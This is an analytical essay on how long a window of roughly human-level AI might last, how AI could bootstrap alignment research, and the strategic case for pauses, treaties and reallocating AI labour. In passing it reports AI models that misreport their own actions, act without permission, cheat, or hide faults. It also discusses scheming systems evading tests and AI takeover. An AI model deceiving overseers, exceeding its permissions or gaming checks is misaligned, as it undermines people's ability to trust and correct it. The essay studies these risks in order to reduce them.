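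That judgement is a fuzzy task, and its errors may be hard to see. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", so the model being tested would know what the test was for. As AI improves, some of its arguments may become too hard for anyone to follow.

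Errors can also enter when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system isn't scheming but all rest on the same assumption about how models work. Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 20% chance of scheming before testing, and that a system that isn't scheming always passes a test while a scheming one passes half the time. If it passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%, but tests that share an assumption could lower that chance much less.

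Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten tests. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Ninety more tests based on the same assumption would lower it only to 2.4%. A huge AI workforce could produce those ninety tests in a week, but they would provide much less evidence than one test that relied on a different assumption.

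Copies of one AI have the same weights and training, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of human researchers, who also share assumptions. Other sciences have often recovered from shared errors through later experiments, as physics did when it gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether". In alignment, researchers might discover a shared error by deploying a misaligned AI.

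Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but think neither is ready. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks they can't. Or they could use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI, for example by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are related.

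Carlsmith is more hopeful, but the two sides want many of the same experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also propose asking non-experts to solve finished research problems that the AI hasn't seen. The two sides disagree mainly about how far success in such trials would justify trusting AI with conceptual work, and nobody has yet run enough trials to settle the question. For now, the argument about shared errors is a strong objection to any plan that treats the volume of AI research as evidence of safety, but a weaker objection to using AI for experiments while people keep the final judgement and are willing to withhold deployment.

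### Why a short window makes errors harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues point out that the volume of AI research will pressure reviewers to work quickly. In the earlier two-window example, people can check only 4% of the AI's work in the six-month window, compared with 80% in the three-year window. The six-month window also has more research overall and far more unchecked research.

A short window also leaves less time to find out that everyone has made the same mistake. Building a second method on different assumptions can take months, and so can repeating a result on another developer's models. The systems will probably also change faster, so evidence about one may be out of date by the time people need to decide about the next.

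A longer window helps only if the extra time goes into independent methods and criticism by people who didn't do the original work. A developer could spend three years collecting more studies of the same kind and end up more confident without being any safer. This is a reason to develop some of those methods before the window opens, even for someone who expects it to last only months.

### What people should do now

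Cotra similarly told Wiblin that in many cases people should specialise now in the work that will be hardest for AI to do later. Her main example is protection against pandemics. AI might soon design good vaccines and protective equipment, but building factories and stockpiles takes a long time, and AI may not help much with that. The same reasoning applies to training researchers and building secure data centres.

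She recommends slow projects only before an intelligence explosion starts. Once one has started, she would switch to projects that pay off quickly. A slow project is worth starting if there is still time to finish it, which depends on when the window opens as well as how long it lasts. A brief window therefore doesn't rule out slow preparation, though one that opens soon may. For example, a three-year security project would be too late for a window that opens in one year and lasts six months, but it would be ready for one that opens in four years, even if that window lasted only three months.

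The usable window may also be shorter than it looks, because AI may become good at AI research before it is useful for alignment, as Cotra worries. Suppose superintelligence arrives 12 months after AI takes over AI research, but AI can do fuzzy alignment work only after the first eight months. That leaves four months for it. The fast version of Carlsmith's sequence takes five months, so people would have to finish at least one month of it beforehand.

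Cotra says AI helps her friends in machine-learning research much more than it helps her with strategy and grant decisions, which suggests a gap of this kind. The results on benchmark creation suggest the same gap. Cotra hopes that developers could use AI that is good at AI research to fill in the missing skills, for instance by training a model for moral philosophy or defence against biological weapons. That would also take time, and developers would need a way to judge how good the new skills were.

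Carlsmith says the gap might be small because companies that want AI to do fuzzy work in business, medicine and science have a strong incentive to learn how to evaluate that work. But he worries that they may automate AI research first and turn to the other fields only when most of the intelligence explosion is over.

Funders can respond to AI's uneven abilities by changing what they pay for. Cotra suggested that her organisation might shift towards more mathematical safety research if AI turned out to be good at mathematics, since AI could then do a lot of it. AI has since become very good at mathematics. This favours posing useful mathematical questions now, which still requires people, and leaving many of the proofs to AI.

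### Two ways to prepare for a brief window

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) asked what a developer should do if it expected to have an AI by 2027 that could replace its top researchers, and would accept a delay of at most three months. He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment and no major treaties. His minimum goals were to prevent theft of the model and to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't successfully scheming. That AI might then do 100 years of human safety research in less than a year.

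Hobbhahn put the measures he thought indispensable in a first layer:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and true to what actually drives their behaviour
- monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions in detail
- control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming
- research into how scheming develops, and tests of whether the safeguards work
- strong physical and computer security

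His second layer contains improvements to current alignment training, basic research, greater openness about safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. He supported continued basic research on how models work inside and on scalable oversight, but thought it too risky to rely on with two or three years left. He also suggested, without having thought it through, that researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later than to run many experiments themselves.

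Security is hard to prepare late. Hobbhahn thought developers probably couldn't reach the highest recommended level of security within two or three years. Some measures a company would need when it automates its research might take a few years to develop, so it would have them in time only if it started before they seemed necessary.

The plan is well suited to a window that opens soon. Much of its first layer is useful however long the window lasts, because people need to contain an AI researcher whether they use it for three months or five years. But the first layer mostly guards against theft and scheming. A developer could carry it out perfectly and still have no reliable way to judge an honest AI's conceptual research. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, methods for evaluating that research belong in the first layer too.

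A reader pointed out that the plan leaves almost everything to the companies because it assumes governments won't act in time. The reader's alternative for the same short period was to demonstrate dangerous abilities, brief senior officials, and prepare proposals that a government could adopt if it suddenly became worried. These all take only months, so work on institutions isn't always slow.

Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach has to be ready whenever powerful AI arrives, so Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety measures that fit into current methods of building AI. These measures are useful if the window opens next year and may still be if it opens in ten years. They therefore give less attention to research that would need a different way of building AI, even though that research might matter most in a long window.

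### A portfolio for people who aren't sure

Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors and formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, has cofounded the nonprofit Resolution to pursue several neglected lines of research at once. They include learning theory, which studies what models can learn from data, and complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. Resolution will also work on scalable oversight, the personas that models adopt, the theory of agents, and philosophy.

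Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years but allows that it might take 10 or 20. He works on theory despite the shorter forecast because all the experimental evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. He expects AI's behaviour to change as it becomes more capable than its supervisors, and theory might reveal problems with such systems before anyone builds them.

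He also thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, since AI can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. If so, theory could be useful in short windows too. A question stated clearly today could lead to a proof within a few weeks of a window opening. Even a proof that some training method can't work would help, because developers could drop that method and put their effort elsewhere.

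The portfolio hedges mainly against uncertainty about which approach to alignment will work, and only partly against uncertainty about the window's length. Both kinds of hedging make sense, but they can conflict, because six lines of research may each be too small to produce anything in a year. Breadth is easier to justify for work that AI will be able to continue. It also makes shared assumptions less of a problem, since results from learning theory and from experiments on models are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

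### Three months, one year and five years

Of the six kinds of work, evaluating AI-written research most deserves more effort now. It is useful however long the window lasts, AI agents are still poor at it, and without it people can't safely use most of the research that AI produces. Experiments on models are also useful at every window length, but AI can already do many of them, so there is less reason for people to do them in advance. Security work has to start early because parts of it take a long time. The usefulness of training and treaties depends more on when the window opens than on how long it lasts, unless it lasts for years.

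The table roughly shows what people could still get done after the window opens. Anything they need that isn't in the relevant column has to be ready beforehand.

| Work | Three months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Short experiments that people have already designed | Several rounds, with some tests lasting days | Long tests, repeated on each new generation |
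| Evaluating AI-written research | Applying methods that already work | Testing and improving existing methods | Developing new methods and learning where they fail |
| Theory | Proofs for questions people have already posed | Some new results, with little time to judge new concepts | New concepts, with time for criticism |
| Security | Software fixes and tighter access | Finishing projects already under way | New buildings, hardware and staff |
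| Training people | Moving experienced researchers to urgent tasks | Retraining people from nearby fields | Training new researchers |
| Institutions and treaties | Carrying out emergency plans already written | Narrow rules, or agreements among a few parties | New agencies and possibly a treaty |

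## Can the window be lengthened, and should a plan count on that?

Most of this work could be done in five years of roughly human-level AI, but very little of it in three months. Most estimates of the window's length assume that nobody slows AI development on purpose. But developers decide how quickly to build the next system, and governments can limit them, so the length is partly a choice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the chance of disaster also depends on how people build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

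In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers to focus on fast takeoff, where early work matters most. But they thought it would be a mistake to base an overall strategy on the same assumption, because strategy can change how likely a fast takeoff is. For example, a researcher building a lie detector can assume that the window will be brief, since the detector will hardly affect its length. A funder choosing between lie detectors and a campaign to limit automated AI research can't assume that, because the campaign's main benefit would be a longer window.

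The assumption can even reverse a decision. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain and would probably be hard to understand. That makes it a bad design if takeoff will be fast anyway. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought slow takeoffs were so much safer that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic design.

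### What a longer window is worth

The expected-value model in the earlier comparison of the two plans held the probability of a brief window fixed. If people can change it, the overall chance of success is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of a brief window, s is the chance of success in a brief window and l is the chance of success in a long one. For illustration, suppose p is 60%, s is 20% and l is 50%. The overall chance is then 32%.

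| What people achieve | Chance of a brief window | Success if brief | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| They make a brief window less likely | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| They prepare better for a brief window | 60% | 25% | 35% |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| They prepare better, but their work also speeds AI up | 70% | 25% | 32.5% |

Cutting the chance of a brief window from 60% to 50% raises the overall chance of success by 3 percentage points, as much as raising the chance of success in a brief window from 20% to 25%. A planner who treats the window's length as a fixed forecast would consider only the second option. Nobody knows which is easier, but a campaign for a slowdown doesn't have to be very effective to compete with technical work.

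The last row matters especially for bootstrapping, because preparing AI to do alignment research can also make it better at building more capable AI. If the preparation raises the chance of a brief window to 70%, it loses most of its benefit, and at 72% it loses all of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a related worry, that publicising the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it.

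The calculation also depends on how people use the extra time. If success in a long window were only 30%, the same ten-point shift would gain one point instead of three. A window that people lengthen on purpose may also turn out differently from one that is long because AI research is hard. Developers who agree to slow down are probably more careful in other ways, but they could speed up again at any moment, which they couldn't do if the research itself were the obstacle.

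### How much time political will could buy

Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how hard governments and companies are trying to prevent an AI takeover, and by how much time this gives them for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
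| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Almost none |

He adds a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to create more political will.

These times are how much each plan adds to the window, not forecasts of its whole length. Under Plan D, AI still takes some time to go from human level to superintelligence, but nobody can extend that time for safety. Under Plan C, the company adds a few months to whatever the window would have been.

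Greenblatt's original estimates of takeover risk were 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He has since said that moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by significantly less than these figures imply, with Plan A nearer 19%. Making Plan A five percentage points more likely and Plan D five points less likely would cut overall risk by 1.9 points on the original figures and 1.3 on the later ones. Time accounts for only part of the difference between the plans, since a world that can enforce an international agreement would probably also spend more on safety and take warnings more seriously.

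Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal. This is sensible advice for someone who can improve a company's safety work but can't influence a treaty. As advice for everyone, it has the weakness that Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned about, because it starts from the likely level of political will, which some people could change.

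### When a leading company should stop

Greenblatt later worked on an alignment roadmap for a Plan C world, published as a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, and that its leaders will accept a costly slowdown of several months. The company has to decide when to slow down, because it can use its lead only once.

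The roadmap advises waiting until AI is just capable enough for a handoff, even if it isn't yet aligned enough for one. By default, the company should then:

1. stop making its AI more capable in general
2. spend most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and better at safety work
3. hand over on purpose, once the evidence is good enough
4. leave some of the lead unspent, so that the AIs in charge of the next stage don't have to rush

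The argument for pausing late is that a month of pause produces far more safety research when the AI doing it is more capable, and that researchers can study the kind of system they have to align. This argument depends on the risk before the pause being fairly low and on the company's safeguards holding until then.

Gan's model supports the opposite advice, since pausing immediately worked best in it even when safety research became three times as productive during the takeoff. The roadmap assumes a much bigger change, from AI that gives only modest help to AI that could do nearly all the safety work. I think the case for waiting is good if that change happens before the company loses control, but poor if AI remains bad at fuzzy tasks until very late.

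The roadmap gives reasons to depart from its default. A company with an unusually large lead has time to pause earlier as well. Slowing down early also gives up little of the lead if rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, since they would slow down too. A company might go further before pausing if the AI's limited ability was holding back safety research. According to the roadmap, this probably won't be the usual problem. Human understanding is more likely to be the bottleneck, in which case smarter AI would mostly produce more work that nobody had time to check.

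How much the pause helps depends on how fast AI would otherwise progress. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, pauses for five months and keeps one month in reserve. The pause would more than double a window of four and a half months, but would lengthen an 18-month window by only about a quarter. The shorter window would then last nine and a half months, long enough for the fast version of Carlsmith's sequence but not for the slow one, which needs 26 months.

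Six months may be optimistic. Cotra told Wiblin that she expects the leading few companies to be within a month of one another when AI begins to automate AI research. A company acting alone could then lengthen the window by only weeks. She also thinks the gaps could widen later, because accelerating growth favours whoever reaches each stage first.

The authors say that an AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a few months is too little time. They expect real companies to do worse, by training AI past the right stopping point and then handing control to it without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what is happening.

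### Ten years instead of one

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what a much longer delay might look like. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, sets out its four principles:

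- Governments ban the rapid acceleration that comes from AI automating AI research.
- Developers publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres.
- Companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders.
- If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the computing power that they have added since it began.

In the *AI 2040 Plan A* scenario, governments pause development in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. This comes close to deliberately lengthening the human-level window. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors wrote that it gives people a huge amount of time with roughly human-level AIs.

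Plan A therefore doesn't replace bootstrapping. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve alignment in a few years. He considers three months absurdly short, partly because developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their training. An AI might also hide its faults, so developers couldn't reliably tell from testing and fixing it when the work was finished.

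Cotra wants a similar amount of time but puts more weight on how people use it. If clear evidence showed that AI was about to go from automating AI research to vast superiority over humans in a year, she would want the transition to take 10 or 20 years. She would rather developers advance slowly, with many small pauses, than stop for ten years and then restart at full speed. She would also want them to shift AI labour from building better AI to protecting people from it during the transition.

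As a rough calculation, suppose six years of ordinary progress separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and one round of aligning and checking a new system takes three months.

| Path | Rounds while AI is advancing | Progress made in each round |
|---|---|---|
| One year at full speed | 4 | 18 months |
| Nine-year pause, then one year at full speed | 4 | 18 months |
| Ten gradual years | 40 | Less than 2 months |

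The long pause gives people nine more years to prepare, but they still have to make the same four large jumps. On the gradual path, what they learn from each system is much more likely to apply to the next. But a full stop is simpler to define, since a speed limit requires people to agree on how to measure progress.

A ten-year transition would not feel slow. If it contained the 10 to 30 years of progress that Cotra expects, AI would advance at one to three times the ordinary pace. In *AI 2040*, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37.

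Amodei asks for less. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then, whereas they can learn a lot from current models. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among democratic countries, and finally coordination with governments such as China's. By November he was also proposing legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, though he still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

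### What developers and governments did in late 2026

Withholding a model from customers doesn't lengthen the window if the developer keeps using it for research. It could shorten the window, because the developer could use the chips that would have served customers for research instead.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept a flawed model from the public but did little to delay more capable ones. The company had planned to release it in October, but tests showed that the model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and sometimes acted without permission. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended to train the same base model further and build later GPT-6 models from it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

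A week earlier, OpenAI had taken the more relevant step of pausing training of its most advanced models, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In a November 18 statement, summarised by Inc. Russia, the company described such pauses as temporary. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Both companies have accepted some delay in development itself, but neither example shows that a company would stop for many months while a rival continued.

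The leading companies haven't slowed down together either. In August, OpenAI was delaying an earlier Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own models needed no pause as long as it followed its planned safeguards. About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest cybersecurity abilities limited to trusted testers. Anthropic released updated models at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were trying to impress investors before going public.

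Anthropic also had a stronger model, Model 2, that it didn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI is another developer, as saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new abilities from the public.

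By November, the gap between internal and public models was alarming people inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions there. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many employees doubted whether anyone could safely release the strongest systems. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that a model can still be dangerous when only the company's own staff use it, and that it might slow its work even if this hurt its business. Outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are, but the report is good evidence that the pressure for a slowdown now comes partly from the companies' own employees.

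Governments have done less to limit the pace. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their systems, and have ways to shut the systems down. Signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including losses of control.

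Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The commitments also don't limit how fast AI may advance. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that didn't sign. Shared tests and incident reports could help a later agreement work, but they lengthen the window only if somebody has the power and the will to act on them.

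The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, reacted badly to Amodei's first essay. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Their positions may not be final. In November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and said that a White House accord had backed measures similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline falls far short of a joint limit on AI research, but it would be useful if an incident made both governments want such a limit.

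### Rivals that keep going

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone less careful will take the lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that after a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that stopped training for a year might similarly lose its influence without delaying AI.

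One reply is to slow down by no more than the lead, as the roadmap recommends, and another is to lengthen the lead. Amodei wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. His argument would no longer hold if Chinese developers could keep advancing on their own.

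Companies could also slow down together. If the two leaders are a month apart and the third company is six months behind them, an agreement between the leaders would extend the possible delay from one month to six. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that the largest developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which progress would require extra safety guarantees. Cotra warned Wiblin that a contract between companies to divert computing power to safety would probably break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support.

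The roadmap also considers a company that stops and lets itself be overtaken. It could put all its resources into safety, share the results with whoever gets ahead, and show governments that it meant its warnings. The authors think company leaders are very unlikely to accept this, and that rivals might not use the results anyway.

### Agreements that fail

A treaty would be useless if a country could secretly keep building more capable AI. Supporters of Plan A answer that advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, which only a few companies make and mostly sit in data centres too large to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo expects a secret project using the rest to fall far behind the open ones.

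That is convincing for the first few years, but less so for a decade. Suppose a secret project has 1.5% of the chips. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and software supplies half of that growth, better software makes the same chips about three times as useful each year. After a little under four years, the project could do as much with its hidden chips as the whole world could when the agreement began. Plan A would make this easier, because everyone else would be publishing their methods. The secret project would still be behind the open ones, but it might build something dangerous without any of their checks. A long agreement therefore needs defences against AI built in secret, as well as inspectors who keep finding hidden chips.

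An agreement that collapses could also leave the world worse off. Kokotajlo points out that chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the parties then resumed racing, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and the window could be far shorter than if they had never slowed down. The principle of reversibility is meant to address this risk. Under Plan A, each side could disable the other's new data centres, or both would build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

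Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 20% without an agreement, 50% with one that holds, and 10% if one collapses into a faster race. The agreement is then worth attempting if it has more than a 25% chance of holding. If reversibility works only partly, so that the chance of success after a collapse is 15%, the threshold falls to about 14%. If it works fully, a collapse returns the chance of success to 20%, so attempting an agreement can't lower it. I doubt that it would work fully, because the parties would keep the knowledge they had gained and might hesitate to destroy data centres that their economies had come to rely on.

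Cotra's gradual approach also reduces this danger. If AI keeps advancing while the chips accumulate, less unused potential builds up, so AI capabilities would jump less if the agreement collapsed. The parties would also have less reason to break the agreement, since they would keep getting better AI.

### Planning for a slowdown that may not come

The best-known proposal for a long window is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of it or something like it happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo cites a risk of catastrophe of about 15% even if it happens, and he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

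An unlikely slowdown is worth working for if it would help enough, but it may still be a mistake to rely on one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that lengthens the window to ten years, and that the window will otherwise be brief. Researchers who prepare only for the ten-year window have a 50% chance of success if they get it and 10% if they don't. Researchers who prepare for a brief window have a 20% chance if it is brief and 45% if it is long, since much of their work remains useful. Overall, relying on the slowdown gives an 18% chance of success, while preparing for a brief window gives 25%. With these invented numbers, relying on the slowdown is better only if its chance is above two thirds.

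Bringing about a slowdown often takes different people from those who would do the technical alignment work. Kokotajlo wants hardware experts to develop devices for verifying an agreement, and policy specialists to press for chip tracking, whistleblower protection and limits on the share of computing power that companies use for research. The roadmap suggests also using AI labour to develop verification technology, once AI is good enough. Governments could adopt these measures quickly after an alarming incident, but only if somebody had already prepared them.

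A delay of a few months is easier to plan on than one of ten years, because the leading company can pause for that long without a treaty. Even so, the company should decide beforehand at what point to stop and for how long, and let outside evaluators check that it follows through. Otherwise its leaders will have to make the decision just when they have the most to lose by stopping.

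## How much of the window would go to alignment research?

The earlier comparison of a short and a long window took the number of AIs assigned to alignment as given. In practice, developers choose how much of their AI labour to assign, so the amount of work depends on that choice too:

alignment work = length of the window × AI labour × share of that labour given to alignment

Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI workers, each as productive as one skilled person.

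| Window | Share for alignment | Work in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 10,000 |
| 6 months | 2% | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 20% | 10,000 |

A tenfold larger share for alignment research makes up for a tenfold shorter window, so someone who forecasts only the window's length knows little about how much of that research will get done.

The formula treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, but some work has to happen in order. The slow version of Carlsmith's sequence takes 26 months, so neither 2,000 nor 20,000 AIs can finish it in six. The fast version takes five months, so it would just fit.

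Researchers in a large team also duplicate one another's work. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 for research effort, ten times the effort gives four times the progress. With 20% of the company's AI labour, the six-month window would then produce 40% as much progress as the five-year window, and matching it would take 93%.

A share that large would also lengthen the window, because AIs working on alignment aren't making AI more capable. On the same assumption, raising the share from 2% to 20% lengthens a six-month window by about three weeks, and raising it to 90% extends the window to about two years. Cotra described to Wiblin a range from what she expects by default, where almost all AI labour goes into building more and better AI, to a full pause, where none does. A developer that moves most of its AIs to alignment has therefore partly paused, though its rivals may not have.

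### Why companies might not switch

Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, argues that companies probably won't put most of their human-level AIs on alignment. They already assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable. Dickens asks why it doesn't make sense to put most of those people on alignment now, if it will make sense to do so with human-level AIs. He expects companies to divide their AIs much as they divide their staff, with a small minority working on safety.

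Dickens expects that when the first company builds human-level AI, the second will be at most a few months behind. The leader will use this competition as an excuse to keep advancing, saying it has to stay ahead, until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

Companies could answer that today's AI is far from dangerous, so they can wait until AI reaches human level to change their priorities. Dickens grants that an ideally altruistic company might do this, but he would find a promise to change later easier to believe if companies were already putting safety first.

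His comparison between people and AIs is imperfect. A company that wanted to double its alignment staff today would have to find and train scarce specialists, whereas it could reassign copies of an AI in an afternoon. The small share of people working on alignment may partly reflect the scarcity of specialists. But reassigning AIs would still mean giving up other uses of the chips they run on, and competition makes that sacrifice feel larger.

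Some evidence supports his point about competition. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its main safety policy and dropped its promise to stop on its own if it had no way to make the next model safe. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would pause development only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted short delays in training, so competition hasn't ruled out every sacrifice.

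A company with a rival a few months behind also has more room for alignment research than Dickens suggests. Suppose the leading company raises alignment's share from 5% to 50%. With the same 0.6 exponent, its capability research slows to 68% of its former pace, and it loses about a third of a month of its lead each month. A three-month lead would last about nine months, and a one-month lead about three. Competition therefore limits how long a company can sustain a large alignment effort, but doesn't prevent it from starting one. Its leaders would have to accept ending up level with the rival, and they might refuse.

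### Would a constant share be enough?

One commenter on Dickens's essay replied that the plan might not need a switch. Suppose a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment both today and once it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce would grow along with its capability workforce, so alignment research might keep pace even as the problem gets harder. AI that speeds up its own development could speed up alignment by a similar amount or more.

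The commenter also suggested that alignment might have a solution that works at every level of ability, and that finding it would complete most of the research. Capability research looks more like an endless series of improvements. Even so, the commenter thought a pause of a few years at roughly human level would massively improve the situation, though it seemed unlikely.

Dickens answered that 5% might be enough but probably wouldn't be. He agreed that a lasting solution probably exists, but his main worry was that alignment is hard enough for superintelligence to arrive before anyone finds that solution.

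The main disagreement is over how fast alignment gets harder compared with building the next system. Suppose the first system requires exactly 5% of the work to go to alignment, or one unit of alignment work for every 19 units of capability work. If that ratio stays the same, 5% is always enough. If each new system needs twice as much alignment work per unit of capability work as the one before, the necessary share rises to about 10%, 17%, 30% and then 46% over the next four systems.

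Nobody has measured how this ratio changes. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment research gets slower feedback than capability research, which is some reason to expect the ratio to rise. It is also unclear whether 5% is enough for current models, which still cheat and misreport their work. The reply shows that a small share could work in principle, but it gives little reason to rely on one.

Another commenter asked why a company would choose any particular share. It might fund alignment only to the extent that misalignment visibly interfered with its other work. A third was more hopeful, because customers want AI that follows instructions reliably and ignores malicious commands hidden in web pages. Companies already compete on such features. But Wentworth's doubt about commercial safety work applies here too, since customers won't ask companies to fix faults that an AI hides.

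### Chips or researchers

The reply to Dickens also depends on what limits each kind of research. Automation increases the supply of researchers much faster than the supply of chips. If alignment research is limited mainly by a lack of researchers, and capability research mainly by a lack of chips, then alignment gains more from automation even if its share stays constant.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. If a field's rate of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power w, progress speeds up by a factor of 100^w, ignoring duplicated work.

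| Type of research | Weight of labour, w | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, at Forethought's central value | 0.5 | 10 times |
| Alignment, if it depends mostly on researchers | 0.8 | 40 times |
| Alignment, if it depends mostly on chips | 0.3 | 4 times |

If the weight for alignment is 0.8, a company could halve alignment's share of resources and alignment research would still speed up more than capability research. If the weight is 0.3, alignment research would speed up less than capability research unless its share rose.

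The commenter who defended a constant share thought that alignment was closer to the first case. Theorists can in principle do much of the work without experiments, which is harder in capability research. Few safety experiments today approach the scale of training a frontier model. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, could test an idea on one chip in half an hour.

Dickens thought theory was underrated too, but pointed out that Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly on the grounds that safety researchers need to study them. If Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will need more computing power as models grow. Work on understanding models from the inside can take an especially large amount. Anthropic researchers looked for the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet represents internally, and estimated that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training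 the model had.

Researchers also disagree about how much chips limit capability research. In Tom's Hardware's summary of the debate, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that a shortage of computing power might not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if research needs both labour and computing power, extra labour stops helping once no more chips are available. If Epoch AI is right, a company would lose little by moving surplus AI researchers to theoretical alignment work, because they would have few chips for capability experiments.

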